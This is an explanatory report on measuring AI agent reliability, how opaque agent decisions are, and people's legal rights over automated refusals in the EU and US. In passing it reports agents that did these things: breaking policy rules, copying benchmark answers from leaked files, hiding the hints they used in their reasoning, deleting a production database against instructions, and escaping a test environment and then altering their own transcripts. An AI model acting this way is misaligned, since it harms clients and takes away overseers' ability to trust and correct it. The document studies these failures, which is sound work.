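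After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked records of the agent's steps for broken rules. These tests produced 12 measures, and the table combines some of them.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| | Trajectory (two measures) | Similarity between runs in the kinds of action taken, and in their order |
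| | Resources | e<sup>−*v*</sup>, where *v* is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their mean |
| Robustness | Faults, formats and rewording (three measures) | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
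| | Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, counting only runs that had one |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate requirement, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

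Success rates rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Results for three models on τ-bench's corrected airline tasks show how uneven the progress was. The figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

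| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

### Consistency and rewording

The success rate in the table nearly quadruples, while outcome consistency rises by only 0.07. The paper specifies five runs per task, but these figures fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for instance, is 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. On that basis, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs, so its pass^3 was about 70%. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency looks good because it failed at least 16 tasks every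 time.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, combines the results from both benchmarks. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents and is only loosely related to success rate. One agent with a 71.1% success rate scores 0.71, while the agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7%, scores 0.80. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

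When they repeated a task, agents also varied more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they took. A bank's agent might check a customer's identity before opening her account in one run and after opening it in another. Both runs could end with the right balance, but the second would break the bank's procedure.

Technical faults reduced performance less than the researchers expected, because most models recovered from timeouts and malformed data. Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks fell by 13%, from 60.3% to about 53%, while GPT-5.5's did not fall. Robustness is the ratio of a model's success rate with reworded instructions to its rate with the original ones, so even a weak model can get a perfect score. Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00, as GPT-5.5 did, but it completed few tasks with either wording.

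Most of the latest models handled rewording well on τ-bench, while several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the difference lies in the tasks. An airline agent can take only a few valid actions on a booking, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On the open web, it can lead to a different search, and every later step builds on that search. If they are right, an agent that passes a test on refunds may still be sensitive to wording when a client asks for broader research or advice.

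### Stated confidence

Calibration and discrimination both measure an agent's confidence, but an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a shop's agent gets 80 refunds out of 100 right and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is only 0.5, no better than guessing, because its confidence is the same for the 20 wrong refunds as for the 80 right ones. A shop that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs good discrimination.

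Agents have become much better calibrated. On the airline tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 11 for GPT-5.5. The calibration errors on τ-bench were mostly overconfidence, which is more dangerous for a client than underconfidence.

Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and has worsened in some recent models. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 means that a randomly chosen successful airline run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one 72% of the time, which is useful but far from dependable. In the researchers' tests on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence runs made no clear difference to the success rate among the rest for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a benefit, and it was modest. Across both benchmarks, the agent with the highest success rate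 on Princeton University's dashboard (80.0%) has a discrimination score of only 0.54.

These results apply to the confidence an agent reports when asked. Developers could also study a model's internal calculations or train a separate program to predict failure, but a business that rents a model over the internet generally can't see those calculations. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reports because ordinary deployers can get them.

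### Wrong charges and refunds

On the airline tasks, the AI judge checked whether agents exposed private data, changed bookings without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks, or gave in to pressure to break the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

Recent models broke rules far less often than older ones. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 in 6.4%. Even 6.4% is high for an agent that moves money. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 complaints a month for a shop would break a rule in 640 of them, though ordinary complaints are probably easier than these test cases.

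Newer agents appear to break the rules much less often, but their remaining violations don't seem much milder. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and they describe most violations as low to moderate. The average severity was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, although the GPT-5.5 figure is based on only about five runs with violations.

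### Limits of the study

Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do for clients. The airline tasks include no loan applications, insurance claims or investment decisions, and the study covers only ordinary variation and accidental faults, not attacks. The team used a single harness for each benchmark, and another might have produced different results. An AI judge made the safety ratings and may have made mistakes. Where possible, the team used the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, so deployers who choose a more varied setting to raise the success rate may see less consistent agents.

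Twenty-six tasks are also too few to measure rare, severe errors. An agent that made a severe error in one run out of 50 would have about a one-in-five chance of making none in 78 runs. At a shop with 10,000 cases a month, the same agent would make about 200 such errors a month.

The outcome-consistency measure has changed since the preprint. Princeton University explains on the dashboard that the original formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even if the agent succeeded in four runs out of five. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36, so older figures from the study understate agents' consistency. The new formula overstates consistency when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it will score 0.20 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three, because a small number of runs will often produce mostly successes or mostly failures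 by chance.

The GAIA results also had to be corrected. Before the final version, agents could find answers in a file that the test software had left accessible, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team blocked access to the file and the websites, then reran the tests.

The slow rise in overall reliability is partly due to how the score is calculated. Robustness to faults and format changes was already close to its maximum for most models, so a third of the score had little room to rise. Even the agent with 16.7% success has an overall reliability of 0.69, against 0.87 for the best agent. The individual measures are therefore more informative than the headline comparison, and they show large gains in calibration and compliance but small ones in consistency.

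### Will more capable agents be reliable anyway?

Reliability is worth measuring separately because two imperfect agents with equal success rates can still differ as much as the two insurers' agents did. This may become unnecessary if agents keep improving, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect agent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work and that researchers keep producing harder tests as agents improve.

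If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its pass^5 must lie between *a*<sup>5</sup> and *a*. That range is wide when the average is 80% (33% to 80%) but narrow when it is 99% (95% to 99%).

Yano and colleagues tested several newer models in Japanese, with corrected tasks and scoring. Besides the airline and the shop, their benchmark includes telecom support, where the agent has to guide the customer through using her own tools on her phone. The table gives the average success rate over three runs of each task.

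| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (downloadable) | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small, downloadable) | 49.3% | 35.7% | 50.0% |

Claude Fable 5's telecom result supports the objection. Its success rate was 99.4%, which puts pass^5 at 97% or higher, so the agent must have been consistent as well as successful. Its shop result doesn't show whether it was consistent there, because pass^5 could be anywhere between 43% and 84.5%. Yano and colleagues did not publish pass^k or measure confidence or rule-breaking during the runs.

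Some of the remaining failures were not the agent's fault. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted GLM-5.2's failed runs by cause and attributed the failure to the agent in 34 of 834 total runs, or about 4%. In the shop, it attributed 36 failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. A success rate of 82% on this test therefore doesn't mean that the agent mistreats 18% of customers. GLM-5.2 also played the simulated customer, and Yano and colleagues used it to check that the tasks were solvable, which may have helped it as an agent.

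Some models' success rates depended on the language. On airline tasks with the same content, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 95.1% of the time in English and 85.4% in Japanese. On shop and telecom support tasks, it did slightly better in Japanese. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 92.7% in English to 64.6% in Japanese on telecom support tasks. The simulated customers followed their instructions less faithfully in Japanese, which may explain part of these drops. A deployer with clients in several languages would still need to test the agent in each language.

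Other tests extend τ-bench to more kinds of clients and work. τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telehealth, according to *CAST* (2026), and the latest version of τ-bench adds banking. OpenRouter passes businesses' requests to models that various companies host, and its *τ²-Bench* uses the airline tasks to compare those hosts. The top score on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, for the older GPT-5.1. The same model can perform differently on another company's computers, so a deployer may not be able to predict how well its agent will work from the model's name alone.

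How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose output a person approves, but is unacceptable for an agent that acts alone.

### Evidence from live deployments

None of these tests involved real clients. Live deployments do, but most of the public evidence from them comes from surveys and reported incidents, neither of which gives a failure rate.

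Surveys mostly measure opinion or adoption. Rabanser and colleagues note that unreliability, including false answers and the work of checking them, was the concern raised most often in Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people around the world. Anthropic sells models, and its study can't show how often agents are wrong, because people miss some errors and may have others in mind that they only read about. Salesforce's figure for how many customer-service organisations use agents has a similar limitation, since it includes organisations whether their agents handle cases well or badly. A vendor's figure for "resolved" cases would be more relevant, but only if somebody checked the outcomes. If a case counts as resolved when the customer stops writing, the figure includes customers who gave up.

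Incident counts don't show how often agents fail, because they leave out how many cases the agents handled. If journalists report 50 incidents in a year when agents handle a million cases, and 100 the next year, when agents handle ten million, the count doubles but the rate falls by 80%. Collections such as the AI Incident Database also depend on someone noticing a failure and publishing it. Cursor's invented login rule became public because programmers compared notes on Reddit, but a bank customer who pays the wrong fee may never find out. One entry may also cover a single client or thousands, so the number of entries is a poor measure of total harm.

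Individual cases are better evidence that a particular failure can happen. Rabanser and colleagues examined three cases, in which OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without confirmation, New York City's chatbot gave unlawful advice, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They conclude that their measures could have revealed each weakness before release. That is plausible for Operator, because a test for unconfirmed purchases targets exactly what went wrong. It is less certain for New York's chatbot, which they suggest might have given different answers to the same question. If it had given everyone the same unlawful answer, its outcome consistency would have been a perfect 1. They reached these conclusions after the failures and did not run the tests on the products.

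Short benchmark tasks are likely to miss failures that emerge over long interactions. Existing benchmarks mostly test runs that last minutes, but a client's dispute with an insurer or a bank can go on for weeks. Soon after Microsoft launched a preview of Bing Chat in 2023, users found that it became more erratic in long conversations. It invented sources, held to false claims after users corrected it, and at times became hostile. Microsoft responded by limiting each session to five replies. Bing Chat was a chatbot built on a much older model, so its failures are weak evidence of how often current agents go wrong.

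## Why is it hard to know how an agent reached a decision?

The opacity of an agent's decisions has four separate sources, and different people are in a position to reduce each one.

| Source of opacity | What stays unknown | Who could do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation inside the model | Which calculations produced the decision | Researchers with access to the model's internals |
| Written reasoning | Whether the stated reasons are the ones that mattered | The developer that trains the model |
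| Trajectories | What the agent read and did, and whether it would do the same again | The deployer, through logs and tests |
| Vendors' secrecy and silent updates | Which model ran, and how anyone tested it | The vendor |

### Computation inside the model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them many times before it produces the next piece of text. Anyone who has the model's files can copy out every activation, but it is hard to know what they mean, because none is labeled "delivery date" or "angry customer" and a single refusal depends on a great many of them at once. By contrast, an employee can read off a lender's scorecard how many points an applicant lost for a missed payment.

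Some recent tools translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two extra copies of the model. One copy writes a description of the original model's activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, on the theory that a description good enough for this must contain much of the same information.

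In a test described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Anyone comparing the tool's result with the reply could see the mismatch, but not its cause. The model's activations, translated into text, suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own figure. A second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported that account. Claude was right in this case, but an agent that did the same with an account balance could give a client a figure that contradicted the bank's records.

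These translations can also be wrong. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many translations and checks them by other methods. In another test, an auditing agent had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every step of a long trajectory. Anthropic has released versions for several downloadable models, but a deployer that rents a model can't use the tool unless the vendor provides the activations.

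Researchers disagree about how completely they will ever understand a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they found that people can concisely describe single neurons, the small units of calculation in a model, and predict when they respond. That would be an advance, but a lender would still need to know how the many neurons involved combined to produce one refusal.

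### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model generates this reasoning as text, and it may leave out things that influenced the result, so a declined applicant who reads it may not learn all the reasons for the decision. An explanation that someone requests afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", is even weaker evidence of how the agent reached its decision.

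*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mention such influences. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. The six types of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and a tag that appeared to give the answer. When a hint had influenced a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning.

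When models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete. Extra training that rewarded right answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

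An insurer's agent could fail in the same way. It might read an employee's note calling a claim suspicious, change its decision from approval to refusal because of it, and then write a page attributing the refusal to the policy's wording. The customer would argue about the wording, and nobody would question the note that led to the refusal.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 downloadable models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models. The rate also varied with the type of hint. The table leaves out the sixth type, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

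| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least often are also the ones that most resemble what a client's file contains. A claims agent will often find an earlier decision or a senior employee's opinion in a file, and rarely a stolen answer key.

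The exact percentages deserve less weight. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's version, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit and the test for acknowledgment was broader, and that the hosted model may also have changed between the two studies. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall acknowledgment rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

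Clients usually see an agent's final message but not its reasoning. In Young's experiment, a rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the instructions were only to select one answer, so the models had little reason to explain their choice. An agent writing a refusal letter has a different task, and this experiment can't show how much its letter would leave out.

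*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for incomplete reasoning in answers to ordinary benchmark questions, without planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

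Written reasoning still has some value. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that it can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it does not exactly match the internal computation. It is better at revealing bad reasons than at confirming good ones. If a lender's agent writes that it marked an applicant down for living in a poor district, the lender has grounds to investigate. If the agent writes only about her income, her district may still have played a part.

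Newer models can also leave more of their reasoning unwritten. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this for problems that would take the student about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability grows as the underlying models improve.

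### A refused refund and its log

Deployers can't do much about a model's internals, but they can record its inputs and outputs. Suppose another customer of the online shop receives a cracked £40 kettle. She reports the damage six days after delivery and sends a photograph three days later. The shop's policy reads: "Customers must report damage, with a photograph, within seven days of delivery." The agent refuses the refund.

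| Entry in a complete log | What the shop can establish |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages and photograph, with times | She reported the damage on day six and sent the photograph on day nine |
| The order lookup and its result | The agent had the right order and delivery date |
| The policy text that the search returned | The agent had the current rule |
| All tool calls | The agent never requested the refund tool, so the payment system did not block a payment |
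| The model version, settings and standing instructions | Which system refused the refund |
| The written reasoning | The text treats seven days as the deadline for the photograph as well as the report |

The shop can now rule out a wrong order, an outdated policy and a failed payment. An employee who thinks a report on day six is enough can also issue the refund without knowing anything about the model's internals.

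The log does not show why the agent read the rule as it did. The rule's ambiguity may be the whole explanation, but the standing instructions might also tell the agent to avoid unnecessary refunds, or the customer's spelling mistakes might have made a refusal more likely. In all of these cases, the agent could cite the seven-day deadline in its written reasoning.

Once this customer has her £40, the cause matters little to her, but it matters a great deal to others. If the rule's wording caused the refusal, the shop can rewrite it. If spelling mistakes make refusals more likely, the shop is treating people who write poor English worse than other customers, and an employee could read hundreds of individual logs without noticing.

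Real logs may be less complete than this one. The log has to keep the policy text that the model received, not just a link, because the shop may edit the page later. If the harness summarised earlier messages, the log has to include both the summary and the originals. It also has to cover the surrounding software, which sometimes issues the final answer itself, as Wang and colleagues found. Keeping all this creates another store of clients' messages and account details that the deployer must protect.

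FINRA's 2026 oversight report covers part of this list. It describes logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

The agent must also be unable to edit its own log. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Outside investigators had the agents' transcripts and written reasoning, but they found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun it to see what it would do.

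### What vendors disclose

A deployer that keeps perfect logs still depends on its vendors for information about the model and the agent software. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They checked eight safety items for each agent, including evaluations, outside testing and protections against harmful actions, and found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing for 66% of the entries on products for building business agents, which a shop or an insurer might use for customer service, compared with 44% for chat products.

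Only ten of the 30 agents provided both a detailed record of their actions and visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning but no detailed records of tool calls. For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. They found no results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

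An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, but the vendor may have run tests that it shares only with paying customers. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. The index excludes agents built for a single field, such as insurance claims, so disclosure for those agents could be better or worse.

An agent's decisions are hard to trace partly because several companies build each agent. The platform's developer can't foresee every use of its product, and the business that sets up an agent can't inspect how the underlying model works. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which chooses among OpenAI's models automatically. HubSpot reports that a security firm tested Breeze, but it does not publish the method or the results.

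Vendors also decide how much of a model's reasoning their customers can read. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared vendors' documentation in May 2026. Anthropic returned reasoning as separate blocks of text, while OpenAI returned a summary and a count of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) but not the reasoning itself. A bank that reads a summary has to trust that it includes the step the bank cares about.

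Silent model updates also make it hard to reconstruct a decision. Suppose a lender tests its agent in March, the vendor changes the model in May but keeps the product name, and the agent declines an applicant in June. The lender has then tested a different system from the one that declined her. If the vendor has withdrawn the June version by the time she complains, nobody can rerun it. Even researchers face this problem, as Young's uncertainty about DeepSeek-R1 shows. Deployers can reduce it by choosing a vendor that offers fixed versions and by recording the version with every decision, but they can't check for themselves that a hosted model has stayed the same.

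### Testing by repeated runs

An auditor who can't see inside a model can still change one detail of a case and check whether the results change. The auditor needs to run each version more than once, because results vary from run to run.

Suppose a lender's agent declines an application from a woman in a poor district, and an auditor suspects that her address counted against her. The auditor runs the application 100 times with her own postcode and 100 times with one from a richer district, changing nothing else. The agent approves it 58 times with her postcode and 72 times with the other.

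The gap is 14 percentage points, but some of it may be chance. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the auditor repeated the whole test, is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.067, or about 7 points.

The gap is therefore about twice its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 27 points, so the postcode probably matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. With 400 runs of each version, the standard error would fall to about 3 points. The auditor should also choose in advance which detail to test, because testing 20 irrelevant details at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average.

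If the gap is real, the postcode affects how likely this version of the agent is to approve this application. The postcode might make no difference for an applicant with a much higher income, whom the agent would approve every time. The auditor also has to change the address everywhere it appears. If the form gives one postcode and the bank statements another, the agent may be reacting to the mismatch rather than the district.

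The test can't show why the agent refused the applicant in the original run. The agent refuses in 42 of 100 runs with her own postcode and in 28 of 100 with the other one. If those rates are exact, at least a third of the refusals with her own postcode (14 of 42) would have become approvals with the other, but nobody can tell whether hers was one of them. Her log might also show a separate mistake, such as a misread payslip, that happened only in the original run.

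A rerun is informative only if it matches the conditions of the original decision. The auditor needs the same model version, instructions and documents, and the tools should return saved results so that 200 test runs don't trigger 200 real credit checks. Agents may also respond differently to cases that look artificial. Using its translation tool, Anthropic found signs that Claude thought it was being evaluated on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of the real conversations sampled. The auditor's copy should therefore look like an ordinary application.

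### Are human decisions any clearer?

Human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer can't inspect her own brain, and the reasons she gives may not be her real ones. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. Similarly, a model can follow a hint and omit it from its reasoning. By this argument, it is unfair to reject an agent for lacking a kind of transparency that employees also lack.

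A hidden quirk in an agent can affect far more people than a hidden prejudice in a human decision-maker. A loan officer's prejudice affects only the applicants she sees, and her colleagues may not share it, whereas an agent's quirk can affect everyone who applies to the lender. It may also affect applicants to rival lenders, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Someone whom one lender wrongly declines could then meet the same problem at the next.

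Managers can also question an officer, compare her answers with what they know of her, and discipline her if she lied. An agent will answer follow-up questions too, but it faces no penalty for a false account, and its answers may be no more reliable than its original reasoning.

In some ways an agent is easier to examine than a person. A lender can record everything the agent read and run the same loan application through it 200 times, whereas a loan officer would recognise the file on the second reading. But this requires the lender to keep the logs and pay for the tests. The applicant can do neither, so she learns only what the lender is willing or legally required to explain.

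## What can a person do about an agent's answer or decision?

When an AI agent refuses someone a loan, a job or medical care, that person may want to know whether a machine made the decision, why, and whom to ask to change it. Their rights depend on where they live and what they applied for. Borrowers who are refused a loan can get reasons in both the European Union and the United States, but the kind of reasons differs. Rejected job applicants in the United States often cannot find out whether software was involved at all.

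### Learning that a machine decided

Suppose a woman in the EU applies online for a €6,000 loan. The lender's agent asks for her bank statements in a chat, and an hour later she receives a refusal.

The EU's AI Act gives a loan applicant the right to know that she was chatting with a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make this clear, unless it is obvious. The duty covers only the conversation and doesn't require anyone to tell her whether an agent decided on the loan. An employee may have reviewed the application and refused it after an agent handled the chat. An agent could also refuse a paper application without communicating with the applicant at all.

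A loan applicant can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to find out whether a person or an automated system decided her application. Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to tell people when it makes automated decisions about them, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The lender's privacy notice should mention this. She can also ask the lender in writing, and it normally has a month to reply.

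The United States has no general equivalent. Federal law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, but the lender doesn't have to mention that software produced the decision.

### When a decision counts as automated

The GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision certainly applies to decisions under Article 22, but it may not apply to others. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A shop's refusal to refund a €40 kettle probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

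An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can put their own case, contest the decision, and demand that someone at the organisation intervene.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a lender could have an employee sign every refusal. European data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidelines under which the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must actually consider the case. However, an applicant can't see how long the employee spent on her file.

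On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. If the Court had agreed, the woman would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, since lenders usually don't know and SCHUFA could have replied that it had decided nothing.

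The same reasoning could cover a company whose agent rates applicants for lenders or employers. If a lender refuses nearly everyone with a poor rating, the rating may count as the decision, and applicants could demand an explanation from the company that runs the agent. The ruling helps applicants much less if the lender treats the rating as one document among many.

### What a European explanation must contain

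A second ruling, of 27 February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, but the customer was still trying to enforce that decision years later.

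The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people couldn't use them. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

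For the €6,000 loan, the lender might write that it counted €700 a month in existing debt payments and would have approved the loan if those payments had been €400. The applicant can check the €700 figure. If €350 of it is for a car loan that she repaid last year, she has good grounds to contest the refusal.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the applicant's interest. National law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. The ruling doesn't entitle applicants to the model itself, and even a perfect explanation doesn't guarantee them the loan.

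### Which European rules apply now

| Rule | What it gives the person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Information about automated decisions, human intervention, a chance to contest | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that she is dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and human review of an automated credit assessment | 20 November 2026 |
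| AI Act, high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Notice that such a system helped decide about her, and human oversight of it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Safety and oversight requirements | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to the last two of these dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 of the AI Act also provides its own right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes the final choice. That right depends on the same high-risk category, so an applicant can hardly count on it before December 2027.

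For the borrower, the directive on consumer credit matters more today. It works through national laws, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026. She has rights under it whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so the lender can't avoid them by having a person sign off on the decision. She can ask for a clear explanation, give her view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A rejected job applicant has no such directive and has to rely on the GDPR.

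### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. "Internal policy" and "insufficient score" aren't specific enough. According to the rule's official commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant wouldn't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and it can't leave out a principal one. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

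The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short. So an American applicant learns which facts mattered, but may not learn how much they would have to change. The Act also gives her no right to have a person reconsider the refusal. If the lender relied on a credit report, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a free copy and dispute errors with the agency that compiled it. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate.

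A lender that uses a scorecard can calculate the principal reasons for its decision. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points on that factor among people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. In this invented example, the applicant falls furthest below the average on missed payments and existing debt, so the notice lists those first.

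| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 32 | 12 |
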